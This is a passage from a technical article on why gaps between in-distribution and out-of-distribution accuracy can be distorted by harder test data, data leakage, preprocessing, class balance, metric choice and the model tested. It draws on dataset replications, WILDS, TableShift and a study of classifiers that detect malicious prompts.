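With ten workers, the matched set is 10/14 the intended distribution and 4/14 the unfiltered pool, and its average true selection frequency is 57% instead of 60%. With 40 workers, the pool's share falls to 4/44, but no finite number of workers brings it to zero.

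The real data fit this account. Engstrom and colleagues showed old and new ImageNet images together to 40 workers each, and measured average selection frequencies of 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. The new set's apparent lead of 2 points became a deficit of 4.5. Both figures are higher than in the first experiment, perhaps because they admitted only workers with good records. But the workers didn't know which set an image came from, so this selection of workers is unlikely to explain the difference between the sets. The problem also appears in the original judgements. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of those judgements per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14.

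"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" estimated how accurate the models would be on the new test set if its images had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as the old set's. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who accept it as an example of its class. Reweighting the images by the new 40-worker estimates reduced the average drop from 11.7 ± 1.0 points to 5.7. That figure is still too large, because even 40 workers give a noisy estimate. The jackknife, a standard method that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, reduced it to 4.6, and a statistical model of the noise gave 3.6 ± 1.5. So about 8 of the 12 points came from images that people were also less likely to accept as examples of their class.

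Engstrom and colleagues suggest several explanations for the remaining 3.6 points. Some workers select more images than others whatever the images show, and the correction doesn't account for this extra noise. The old images have also passed two rounds of judgement, several years apart and perhaps by different standards, while the new ones have passed only the later round. Adaptivity and a real shift may also contribute, but their effects can't be separated with these data. Label errors could instead make the drop look smaller, because some old ImageNet images that no worker selected appear to be mislabelled, and such errors would lower a good model's score on the old test set.

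### Training a model on the second source

Few datasets come with selection frequencies. The fixed-test comparison is a more general control for difficulty, and it adds a model trained on the second source. If this model does as badly on the second test set as the original model, that test set is harder. If it does much better, the original model did badly because it was trained on different data.

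Recht and colleagues tried a small version of this control on CIFAR-10. They added about 1,000 of the new images to the 50,000 training images, retrained a VGG network and tested it on the rest of the new set. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one attempt and to 85.4% in another, recovering at most half a point of the drop, which was more than 8 points. They took this as evidence that either the shift was small or the network couldn't learn the new distribution. A classifier trained to tell the old images from the new ones also couldn't do so reliably, and was right at most 53.1% of the time.

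The new images don't seem to be harder for people, however. Nine graduate students labelled the 5% of images in each set that were hardest for the models, and were 0.8 points more accurate on the new ones. This is weak evidence, because it includes only 115 new images, but it suggests that the new set may be harder for current networks rather than harder in general.

A thousand images may be enough to make a difference, since a similar proportion had a large effect in the WILDS tumour task. Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, adding about 5,100 image patches, less than 2% of the training data. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so at least half of the 22.9-point gap in the fixed-model comparison seems to be due to unfamiliar data. A model trained on more slides from the test hospital would probably do better still.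 The exact figure is uncertain because accuracy varied widely between training runs.

For wheat-head detection, the control changes the result more. The training images come from Europe and the test images from North America and Australia. Wheat is grown more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder for any detector to tell apart. The same model scored 77.1% accuracy on European fields and 51.2% on the others, a gap of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then replaced some of the European training images with half of the test images. On the other half, the model trained on this mix scored 63.3% and the one trained only on European images scored 49.6%. With the test images held fixed, the gap is 13.7 points, which suggests that nearly half of the original gap reflects harder fields.

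The results for individual fields differ much more:

| Photo session | Accuracy with mixed training data | Accuracy with European data only | Fixed-test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 |
| Manhattan, Kansas (third session) | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (first session) | 48.9% | 17.9% | 31.0 |
| Maricopa, Arizona (second session) | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 |

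The Kansas images are fairly easy for a model trained on similar ones, but the European model does badly on them. The Arizona images, with strong contrasts and heads hidden under leaves, are difficult for both models. The European model scores 61 points lower on the second Arizona session than on European fields, but judging by the control, only about 19 of those points are due to the shift.

### What the control costs

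The full control, with equally large training sets, cannot be run in the tumour task because the official training set has 302,436 patches and the test hospital has only 85,054, some of which must be kept for testing. A hospital with enough labelled slides for the full control could also use them to train its own classifier.

Mixing some target data into the training set takes fewer labelled examples, but those examples can no longer be used for testing. In the wheat task, this took about 700 labelled images and left three of the 21 test sessions with fewer than ten images each. In two of those three, accuracy varied so much between training runs that the gaps are unreliable. If learning both sources at once lowers the mixed model's score, the control will also overestimate how much of the gap is due to difficulty.

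Koh and colleagues skip the control for wildlife photographs and computer code because they assigned camera traps and code repositories to training or testing at random. With hundreds of traps and thousands of repositories, neither set should be much harder than the other. That reasoning wouldn't work for the tumour task, because they chose the test hospital for having the most distinctive-looking slides.

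For toxic comments, the control would be useful but isn't feasible. Comments that mention Black people, for instance, make up less than 4% of the training data, too few to train a good model. Koh and colleagues accept that part of the gap between average and worst-group accuracy may come from noisier labels, since annotators may disagree more often about comments that mention some groups.

### When datasets define a class differently

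Noisy labels in the target data lower both models' scores in a fixed-test comparison, so the control counts them as difficulty. A difference in definitions, however, remains in the fixed-test gap, because a model trained on the target data learns the target's definition while the original model keeps the old one. Torralba and Efros give the example of a dataset that defines a car as the rear view of a racing car. No reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car. Such a difference in definitions is a concept shift, but the original model may be classifying exactly as it was trained to.

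The definition of a class also depends on its negative examples, such as the images used in a dataset as "not a car". Torralba and Efros trained a car detector on each of their six image collections and tested it twice on cars from the same collection. The first test used negatives from that collection, and the second used the same number of negatives drawn from all six. Average precision fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. For ImageNet it rose from 60.5 to 65.2, so the pooled negatives were apparently easier for that detector than ImageNet's own.

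The detectors probably mistook some of the new negatives for cars. But Torralba and Efros didn't retrain the detectors with negatives from the whole pool, so it isn't clear whether those images were harder or only unfamiliar.

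## Is the in-distribution score too high because of splitting or preprocessing?

Harder images or unfamiliar negatives widen the gap by lowering the OOD score. A mistake in splitting or preparing the first dataset can widen it just as much by raising the ID score, even if the two distributions are identical.

### Selecting features from pure noise

The standard example comes from *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. The GitHub user devmacrile quotes the passage alongside an attempt to rerun it. The example has 50 samples, split equally between two classes. Each sample has 5,000 random measurements unrelated to its class, so every classifier has a true error rate of 50%. Before cross-validation, the researcher mistakenly uses all 50 samples to pick the 100 measurements that correlate best with the class labels. They then use only those measurements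 to cross-validate a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each sample the class of the most similar training sample. Over 50 simulations, the average estimated error was 3%.

With so many measurements and so few samples, some measurements match the labels by chance. The 100 that match best do so across the whole dataset, including the samples that cross-validation later holds out. In a random set of ten samples, the average correlation between these 100 measurements and the labels was about 0.28, instead of the expected 0. The classifier therefore finds the same accidental pattern in the training folds and the held-out fold, but the pattern doesn't exist in new samples.

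Suppose the researcher now tests the classifier on a second dataset drawn from the same distribution. Accuracy falls 47 points, from 97% to 50%. The lower bound on the distance between the distributions doesn't apply, because the researcher used the held-out labels when choosing the model's inputs.

The remedy is to repeat the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training samples. Stanford University's course page *K-fold cross-validation* has a version of the example with 200 people, 1,000 random genes and labels from coin flips. Selecting the genes inside the folds brings the estimated error back to almost 50%. The page gives an error of 3% for the wrong procedure, which seems too low for these numbers. The best 20 of 1,000 random genes would each separate the classes by only about 0.38 standard deviations, and together they would give an error of roughly 20%. Chance differences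 between the classes reduce the estimated error less when there are more samples and fewer measurements to choose from.

The mistake also occurs with real data. According to the textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation*, in 2002 Ambroise and McLachlan re-examined gene studies with fewer than 100 samples and 2,000 to 7,000 measurements. Cross-validation after feature selection gave error rates very close to zero, but the error on samples held out from the start was 15 to 20 points higher. In one case, the estimated error was zero even after they scrambled the labels.

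### Preprocessing without labels

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman consider it safe to filter measurements before splitting only if the filter ignores the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 measurements with the highest variance. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that even this kind of filtering can bias the score.

The simplest case is subtracting the average from every example. If the average is computed from N examples, including the held-out ones, each of them shifts it slightly towards its own value. After the subtraction, these examples have 1 − 1/N times the original variance, while a new example has 1 + 1/N times. The held-out examples therefore no longer have the same distribution as new ones. With N = 10, the factors are 0.9 and 1.1; with N = 10,000, the difference is negligible.

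Moscovich and Rosset studied variance filters, the grouping of rare categories and rescaling, each followed by a regression. The bias could go in either direction, depending on the data, the learning method and the sizes of the training and validation sets, so this kind of leakage can also make a gap too small. Preprocessing before splitting is common. Of 20 papers published in *Science* over a year and a half that cross-validated a predictive model, seven had preprocessed the whole dataset first. The user guide of LIBSVM, a popular software package, recommends rescaling all the data before splitting. Moscovich and Rosset leave open how much such steps distort published results, a question they consider most relevant to small samples with many measurements. Researchers can easily avoid the distortion by calculating averages, scales and filters from the training part and applying them unchanged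 to the test part.

### Near-copies and familiar people

Information can also leak through the split. Suppose a researcher cuts a long sensor recording into ten-second windows that start every five seconds, so each window shares half its data with the one before and half with the one after. In a random five-fold split, each neighbour of a test window has an 80% chance of being in the training data. About 96% of the test windows (1 − 0.2²) therefore overlap with at least one training window, and a model can do well on them by memorising.

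Video frames cause the same problem. Patil, Jain and Krishnan (2026), in *Beyond the Performance Illusion*, looked for near-copies in VisDrone, a set of 10,209 images from 288 drone videos. They used a pretrained vision network to measure how similar each validation image was to its closest training image, and counted it as a near-copy if the similarity was above 0.95. Random splits produced many near-copies. Their method, which keeps frames from the same video together and also groups videos that look alike, reduced the number by 98.5%. But it forms those groups with the same kind of similarity measure, so a large reduction was almost guaranteed. The number of near-copies also doesn't tell us how many points they added to accuracy.

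Several samples from one person can inflate the in-distribution score even if no two samples are alike. If 100 people, half of them ill, each provide 20 voice recordings, and a random 80% of the recordings go into training, almost everyone will have recordings in both the training and test sets. A model that recognises voices and memorises who was ill could score 100% without learning anything about the illness. On new people from the same population it would do no better than chance, so its score would drop by 50 points without any distribution shift. Patil and colleagues mention the clustering of samples by patient as a risk in medical imaging. Keeping all of a person's samples in the same set removes this shortcut.

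### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

A model can recognise datasets just as it can recognise voices. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin tested classifiers that flag malicious prompts to language models. He used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. A language model processes each prompt, and a logistic regression classifies the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally.

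With activations from the language model Llama-3.1-8B, five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996. The official test parts of six of the datasets gave 0.997, so ordinary held-out tests had the same weakness. After Fomin merged two similar datasets to make 17, LODO validation gave an AUC of 0.912 for all held-out prompts together. The gap is 8.4 points, and Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points across four language models. (The two scores behind the largest gap, 0.998 and 0.829, actually differ by 16.9 points.)

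The classifiers may partly recognise datasets rather than attacks, which would inflate the in-distribution score. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, such as ordinary emails. A classifier that could identify these 11 datasets would label 61% of all the prompts correctly. If it also guessed the more common class in each of the six mixed datasets, it would label 90% correctly without using any information about what makes a prompt malicious.

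The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A classifier that predicts which dataset an example came from was right 89.1% of the time with the activations that the main classifier uses, and 96.6% of the time with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Always guessing the largest dataset would be right about 14% of the time.

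Fomin looked for individual shortcuts among the 50 autoencoder features with the largest weights in a malicious-prompt classifier. Fomin retrained the classifier without each dataset in turn and recorded the smallest share of its original weight that each feature kept. Fourteen features fell below half and were counted as shortcuts, though other reasonable cut-offs give between 7 and 28. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out, so its apparent value came almost entirely from that dataset.

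If these 14 features had caused the gap, removing them should have raised the LODO score. But the average AUC on the mixed datasets hardly changed, going from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin suggests that other features compensated for the removed ones, and explicitly declines to claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

Another experiment was also inconclusive. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets. This lowered overall LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.02. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one dataset and fell by 34.4 on another. Some of the information that identifies a dataset apparently also helps to identify attacks.

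Single-class datasets can't be the whole explanation either. Half the prompts in the mixed dataset jayavibhav are malicious, so recognising the dataset doesn't help predict the label. Yet accuracy was 94.5% on its official test split and only 69.1% when Fomin held out the whole dataset. The two figures come from different samples of jayavibhav, so the 25.4-point difference is approximate. The classifier that scored 94.5% must have learned something else specific to this dataset, perhaps how its malicious prompts are worded or what its makers count as malicious.

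About 10.5% of the data are exact copies across datasets, all of them benign. Leaving out one dataset doesn't remove its copies from the others, so these copies can raise the LODO score too, and Fomin expects a wider gap without them. But combining the held-out prompts into one AUC may exaggerate the gap, because their scores come from 17 separately trained classifiers. The best threshold for flagging a prompt ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, which suggests that the scores aren't directly comparable.

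Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, isolated the advantage of a familiar dataset more cleanly. They studied detectors that flag images unlike those a classifier was trained on. Researchers often fit such detectors on a mix of ordinary images and unusual ones from another dataset. Lee and Kang scored each detector twice on the same images, first after fitting it on other images from the same unusual dataset, then after fitting it only on images from different unusual datasets.

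When a simple linear detector was tested on an unfamiliar dataset, its average AUC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% with ImageNet classifiers, and from 94.5% to 74.7% with classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, that was worse than a formula with no parameters to fit, which scored 80.8%.

The size of the detector made much less difference. In one series of networks, going from 13 parameters to about 540,000 added only 1.6 points to the gap. The gap was several times as large when the detector's inputs revealed which class an image resembled as it was for an equally big detector whose inputs hid this. Lee and Kang studied image detectors, so their evidence doesn't settle what Fomin's classifiers learned, but it shows that familiarity with a dataset can produce a gap of this size by itself.

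### What a random split estimates

A random split can be valid even if the model does worse on data from elsewhere. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved for ordinary linear regression that cross-validation estimates the average error of models trained on other samples from the same population. If Fomin's classifier received new prompts from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, an AUC of about 0.996 would be the right forecast. It is misleading only as a forecast for new sources, which a company that installs such a classifier will face.

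This defence doesn't work equally well for every kind of leakage:

| How researchers obtained the ID score | New data for which it is a fair forecast |
|---|---|
| Choosing features with all the labels | none |
| Calculating averages or scales from all the data | new examples from the same source, if the dataset is large |
| Splitting overlapping windows or video frames at random | other moments in the same recordings |
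| Splitting several samples per person at random | new samples from the same people |
| Splitting several pooled datasets at random | new examples from the same datasets, in the same proportions |

In the noise example, the score is wrong for any use of the classifier. In the last three rows, whether the score is wrong depends on the use. For example, if a handwriting recogniser adapts to its owner, it makes sense to test it on new notes by the same person.

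A LODO score also depends on which datasets remain in training. Two of Fomin's datasets consist of direct requests for harmful content. Accuracy on these two was 71.1% when Fomin held out one at a time, but 44.6% when both were missing from training. A company that encounters a new kind of malicious prompt may therefore see a larger drop than the one measured with LODO.

### Preprocessing and the OOD score

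Preprocessing can also change the OOD score. A language model computes activations at every token (a word or part of a word), so Fomin had to choose where to read them. One option was the end of the user's message. Another was the end of the whole prompt, a few tokens later, after fixed formatting that introduces the model's answer. With activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the choice had very different effects on different held-out datasets:

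| Held-out dataset | Accuracy, end of user's message | Accuracy, end of whole prompt | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| llmail | 71.4% | 29.1% | −42.3 |
| harmbench | 42.8% | 65.0% | +22.2 |
| deepset | 77.7% | 85.3% | +7.6 |
| dolly_15k | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0.0 |
| All 17, weighted by size | 81.8% | 78.9% | −2.9 |

A researcher who used llmail as the only external dataset would conclude that the first position generalises far better, but one who used only harmbench would conclude the opposite. Both datasets contain only malicious prompts, so these accuracies are detection rates at a fixed threshold, and a modest shift in the classifier's scores can change them a lot.

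For the other three language models, Fomin used the layer and position with the best overall LODO accuracy. Choosing settings by their OOD results leaks information from the OOD test data, so those LODO scores are probably a little too high and the gaps are probably a little too small.

In Fomin's comparison, every dataset goes through the same steps, but datasets have often been through different ones because one hospital compresses its images more than another or uses a different scanner. *Augment like there's no tomorrow* (Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues, 2022) tested the effect of such differences by altering the brightness, compression, strength of each stain and other properties of 5,655 images of prostate tissue from a Dutch hospital. The tissue and labels stayed the same, so only the alterations could explain a change in performance.

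Pohjonen and colleagues trained their networks on slides from Helsinki with four kinds of augmentation, which means randomly altering the training images to make a network less sensitive to such changes. Networks trained with each kind did about equally well on the original Dutch images. But after even small changes to the stains, networks trained with two common kinds did no better than guessing, while those trained with the strongest kind did about as well as before. When they doubled the brightness, the AUC with the strongest kind was 0.461 higher than with one of the common kinds.

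They also tested real differences in preparation. Four Finnish laboratories stained thin neighbouring slices of tissue from three patients on three types of glass slide, and two scanners produced 72 images. With the two common kinds of augmentation, the AUC was at least 0.03 lower than with the strongest on 24 and 28 of these images, respectively. Neighbouring slices contain nearly the same tissue, so the preparation probably causes much of the variation between images of the same patient's tissue.

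A change of stain or compression is formally a covariate shift, and a hospital whose images look different will get less accurate results. But this drop in accuracy isn't evidence that the patients or tumours differ, and converting the images or retraining with stronger augmentation might remove it. If the researchers introduced the difference themselves, for example by resizing the two datasets with different programs, the drop may reflect only their choice of software.

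## How do class balance and the choice of metric change the gap?

A classifier can have different accuracies at two hospitals that prepare their images the same way and see the same kinds of tumour, just because one hospital sees tumours more often.

### A drop from the base rate alone

A classifier's true positive rate (TPR), or recall, is the share of positive examples that it labels positive. Its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of negative examples that it labels negative. If a fraction π of the test examples are positive,

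accuracy = π · TPR + (1 − π) · TNR.

Now suppose that the TPR and TNR are the same in both test sets and only the base rate differs. Subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

gap = (π_ID − π_OOD) · (TPR − TNR).

For example, a classifier might detect 95% of tumours but correctly clear only 70% of healthy samples. If half the ID samples and a tenth of the OOD samples contain tumours, the gap is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, or 10 points. Other metrics react very differently to the same change:

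| Metric | 50% positive | 10% positive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.5% | 72.5% |
| Precision | 76% | 26% |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| AUC | same | same |

Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. In 1,000 ID samples the classifier finds 475 tumours and raises 150 false alarms, but in 1,000 OOD samples it finds 95 and raises 270, so precision falls from 76% to 26%. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls by about half as a result. The base rate doesn't affect balanced accuracy, which is the average of the TPR and the TNR, or AUC, which is the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative.

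If the base rate had risen to 90% instead, accuracy would have been 92.5% and the gap −10 points. When the TPR equals the TNR, accuracy doesn't depend on the base rate, but F1 does. With both rates at 90%, F1 falls from 0.90 to 0.64 as the base rate goes from 50% to 10%. Average precision also depends on the base rate, so it helps that Torralba and Efros used the same base rate in all their test sets.

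A model can get worse at a fixed threshold while its AUC stays the same. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC* that AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner lowers every score by 0.3, the AUC doesn't change, but a threshold of 0.5 chosen on the old images may now miss many tumours. They suggest also reporting how much the true positive and true negative rates change at fixed thresholds.

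### Real shifts and artefacts

A change in the base rate can be a real label shift, and the people who use the model will notice it. At a screening clinic where 10% of samples contain tumours, the classifier in the example misclassifies 27.5% of samples, and about three in four of the samples it flags are healthy. Labelling every sample healthy would misclassify only 10%.

But the classifier hasn't become worse at recognising tumours, and a new threshold may recover much of the loss. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, split the log odds that an example is positive into two terms:

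log [P(positive | x) / P(negative | x)] = log [P(x | positive) / P(x | negative)] + log [π / (1 − π)].

Only the last term contains the base rate. When the base rate falls from 50% to 10%, every sample's odds of being a tumour fall to a ninth of their previous value. A sample with an 80% chance of being a tumour, or odds of 4 to 1, now has odds of 4 to 9, a chance of 31%. If the model's probabilities were right before the shift, the clinic will make the fewest errors by flagging only samples that score above 90%, instead of 50%.

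In many benchmarks, the base rate comes from how the data were collected, not from the source itself. Somebody may have collected 500 malicious prompts and 4,500 harmless ones because harmless ones were easier to find. Parker and colleagues note that class proportions in gene studies may also be unrelated to how common a disease is. A gap that comes from such a choice is an artefact that users won't experience.

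Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) changed the base rate on purpose in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, building shifted test sets for 79 two-class datasets. They increased the share of positives by up to a factor of two where positives were the minority, and reduced it by up to half where they were the majority. Their main metric for these datasets is F1. With the TPR and TNR from the tumour example, F1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.79 as the base rate goes from 20% to 40%, and fall from 0.88 to 0.72 as it goes from 60% to 30%. Whether such a shift looks harmful therefore depends partly on which class the researchers call positive. Moving positives into the test set also leaves fewer for training, so the models differ.

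### Reweighting to a common base rate

To remove the effect of the base rate, one can choose a common value π* and recalculate the accuracy on each test set from its own TPR and TNR:

reweighted accuracy = π* · TPR + (1 − π*) · TNR.

This is the same as weighting each positive example by π*/π and each negative one by (1 − π*)/(1 − π). In the tumour example, going from 10% to 50% positives gives each OOD positive a weight of 5 and each OOD negative 0.56. The OOD accuracy returns to 82.5% and the gap disappears.

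Setting π* to 0.5 gives balanced accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes it alongside plain accuracy in a benchmark of 12 datasets where classes or groups change in frequency. A clinic that expects 10% of its samples to be positive would learn more from π* = 0.1. Large weights also magnify the effect of chance errors on the score. If a test set has only 20 positives, one more missed tumour lowers balanced accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

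Reweighting predicts the accuracy at another base rate only if the inputs within each class stay the same. Suppose the screening clinic mostly finds small, early tumours, while a specialist centre treats large ones. Counting each of the clinic's tumours five times raises the base rate, but the tumours in the test set are still mostly small. If a gap remains after reweighting and is too large to be sampling error, something besides the base rate has changed. The absence of a gap doesn't show that only the base rate changed, because a higher TPR and a lower TNR can cancel each other.

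### Label shift in 15 tabular tasks

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) found that gaps tended to be larger when the base rate changed more. It used fixed-model comparisons to test 19 learning methods on 15 two-class tasks, such as predicting sepsis or loan repayment. Label shift, measured as the squared difference in base rates, had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the gap, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The paper's measures of covariate shift and concept shift had no clear relationship with the gap.

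Gardner and colleagues also predicted OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and label shift with a linear regression, and report an R² of 0.996, which would mean the two explain nearly all the variation in OOD accuracy. But refitting the regression to the published results of one method, CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, gives an R² of only 0.74, compared with 0.60 for ID accuracy alone. R² normally compares a model's errors with those from always predicting the average. Using the errors from always predicting 0 instead raises the CatBoost figure to 0.99, so they may have used that version.

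In some tasks, the gap comes entirely from the change in base rate. All 12 methods tested on the childhood lead task, which is to predict high levels of lead in the blood, scored 97.1% on ID data and 92.0% on OOD data. Answering "no" for every child gives the same scores, because 2.9% of the ID cases and 8.0% of the OOD cases are positive. Eleven of 12 methods on the sepsis task and eight of 12 on the loan task also match a constant "no". For those eight, the loan gap is 31.4 points, exactly the difference in base rates. Even a method designed to withstand label shift matched a constant "no" on a health insurance task, where its score fell from 77.6% to 36.4%.

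The base-rate formula also limits how much of a gap label shift can explain. The largest gaps are on ASSISTments, where the task is to predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly and the OOD data come from other schools. CatBoost makes errors on 5.7% of the ID examples. Even if all of them were false positives, the TNR would still be 81.3%, and the TPR would be 100%. With those rates unchanged, the fall in the base rate from 69.5% to 43.7% would cost only 0.258 × 0.187 = 0.048, or 4.8 points. The same calculation for the four tasks with the largest label shifts gives:

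| Task | Share of positives, ID → OOD | CatBoost's gap (points) | Most that the base rate alone could cause (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments | 69.5% → 43.7% | 35.9 | 4.8 |
| Loan repayment | 25.5% → 56.9% | 14.5 | 30.6 |
| Public health insurance | 22.4% → 63.6% | 12.4 | 34.2 |
| College completion | 12.7% → 31.1% | 7.2 | 6.2 |

So at least 31 of the 35.9 points on ASSISTments have a cause other than label shift, even though the task contributes to the correlation between label shift and the gaps. The 15 tasks are also not a random sample of shifts. Gardner and colleagues kept only tasks with a significant gap and, where several ways of splitting the data were plausible, chose the one with the largest gap.

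The negative gap on Adult Income in *When to Trust a PFN* is a more recent example of the effect of the base rate.

### Test sets with one class

The base rate has the largest effect when a test set has only one class, as some of the malicious-prompt datasets do. Accuracy then equals the TPR if all the examples are positive, or the TNR if all are negative. The tumour classifier would score 95% on an all-positive set and 70% on an all-negative one. Its ID accuracy is 82.5%, so the gaps would be −12.5 and 12.5 points, even though it recognises each class as well as before.

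Balanced accuracy and AUC need both classes, so they are undefined on a set that contains only one. F1 is also uninformative on a set of only negatives, because it is 0 if there are any false alarms and undefined if there are none.

Small cross-validation folds can also end up without positives by chance. Forman and Scholz warned in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (2010) that software may then crash, skip the fold or silently give it a score of 0. They found that even when every fold has both classes, F1 can vary widely with the way researchers combine the folds. In a four-fold test with 15 positives among 1,504 examples, the average of the four F1 scores was 69%. Calculating F1 from the average precision and average recall gave 73%, and calculating it from the total true positives, false positives and false negatives gave 58%. In their simulations, only the last method had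 almost no bias. If the ID and OOD scores are calculated with different methods, a gap of this size can appear without any shift.

### Pooled and averaged AUC

Researchers can combine AUC across folds by averaging the AUCs of the individual folds, or by pooling the scores from all the folds and calculating a single AUC. Pooling assumes that a score of 0.6 means the same thing from each fold's model, although the models had different training data.

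Suppose the first model scores its two positives 0.9 and 0.8 and its two negatives 0.6 and 0.5. The second scores its positives 0.4 and 0.3 and its negatives 0.2 and 0.1. Each model ranks its own examples perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. In the pooled list, however, the second model's positives rank below the first model's negatives, so only 12 of the 16 positive-negative pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.75.

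Forman and Scholz found a similar effect with a real text classifier. The AUCs of its four folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, which average 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. They recommend averaging unless the study is also meant to test whether scores are comparable across folds. In LODO validation, averaging means leaving out every dataset that has only one class. Pooling keeps those datasets, but the pooled AUC reflects differences in scale between the models as well as their ability to rank examples. Pooling can also raise the AUC if datasets with mostly positives happen to get higher scores.

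### Leaving out one example

Researchers with few data often use leave-one-out cross-validation. Each test fold contains a single example, so the only way to calculate an AUC is by pooling predictions across folds. In *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2025, first released in 2024), Austin, Pe'er and Korem proved that each training set reveals the label of the example left out.

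In a dataset of 100 examples, half of them positive, leaving out one positive leaves 49 positives among 99 training examples, a base rate of 49.5%. Leaving out one negative leaves 50 among 99, or 50.5%. In general, the two base rates differ by 1/(N − 1) for N examples. A dummy predictor that ignores the inputs and returns the negative of the training base rate therefore scores every positive −0.495 and every negative −0.505. This ranks every positive above every negative, for an AUC of 1. A dummy that returns the base rate itself has an AUC of 0.

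Real models behave more like the second dummy, because they predict close to the base rate when the inputs carry little information. In Austin and colleagues' simulations on random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers averaged 0.48. Larger folds reduce the problem but don't always remove it. Parker and colleagues had earlier found pooled AUCs below 0.3 with ten folds on small random datasets, while AUCs averaged across folds stayed at 0.5.

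Austin and colleagues correct this bias by removing, for each held-out example, one random training example of the opposite class, so that every training set has the same base rate. On 49 public datasets, each cut to 50 examples, this raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. In four re-analyses of published medical models, it added about 0.02 or less. If a study takes its ID score from leave-one-out cross-validation and its OOD score from a separate test set, the bias lowers only the ID score and makes the gap too small.

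In LODO validation, the same arithmetic can make the gap too large. Suppose half of all examples are positive, and one dataset with a tenth of the examples contains only positives. Leaving it out lowers the training base rate to 44%, while leaving out an equally large dataset of negatives raises it to 56%. A model that relies on the base rate tends to give the held-out positives lower scores than the held-out negatives, which lowers the pooled OOD score.

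## How much does the gap depend on the model?

Two researchers who use the same test sets, metric and class balance can still measure very different gaps if they test different models.

### One pair of test sets, many gaps

When Recht and colleagues compared scores on the original CIFAR-10 test set with scores on their rebuilt one, the best network lost 2.9 points. A classifier that used random image features, one of the best approaches before convolutional networks, lost 12.5. A straight line fits the results of all their CIFAR-10 models well:

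new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Gap (points) | Distance above the line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 0.3 |
| ResNet | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | −0.1 |
| VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 | 0.6 |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 1.1 |

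Subtracting the new accuracy from the old gives the gap that the line predicts:

expected gap = 72.7 − 0.69 × old accuracy.

Each extra point of ID accuracy therefore goes with a gap about 0.7 points smaller. The line predicts a gap of 4.8 points for the best network and 13.6 for the random features, a difference of 8.8. The measured gaps differ by 9.6 points, so ID accuracy alone accounts for most of that difference. The two models score only 1.9 and 1.1 points above the line, and chance can move a score on 2,000 new images by one or two points.

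On ImageNet, the slope is 1.11, so the gap depends much less on the model. The best network lost 10.7 points and AlexNet lost 12.5, although their accuracies on the old test set were 26 points apart.

### Correcting for the ends of the scale

A straight line relating old accuracy to new accuracy can't hold over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 line predicts 0% accuracy on the new test set for a model that scored 43% on the old one, but guessing among ten classes would give 10%. The ImageNet line also fails at the low end. A classifier that used Fisher vectors, another older type of image feature, fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, while the line predicts 18.8%.

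Researchers therefore often fit the line after transforming both accuracies with the logit function,

logit(x) = ln[x / (1 − x)],

which is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. The transformation corrects for the fact that a percentage point means more near the top of the scale, where errors are few. Going from 98% to 99% raises the logit by 0.70, but going from 50% to 51% raises it by only 0.04.

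Suppose a shift halves every model's odds of being right. A model with 50% accuracy falls to 33.3%, one with 80% to 66.7%, and one with 98% to 96.1%. The gaps are 16.7, 13.3 and 1.9 points, but all three models lose the same amount on the logit scale.

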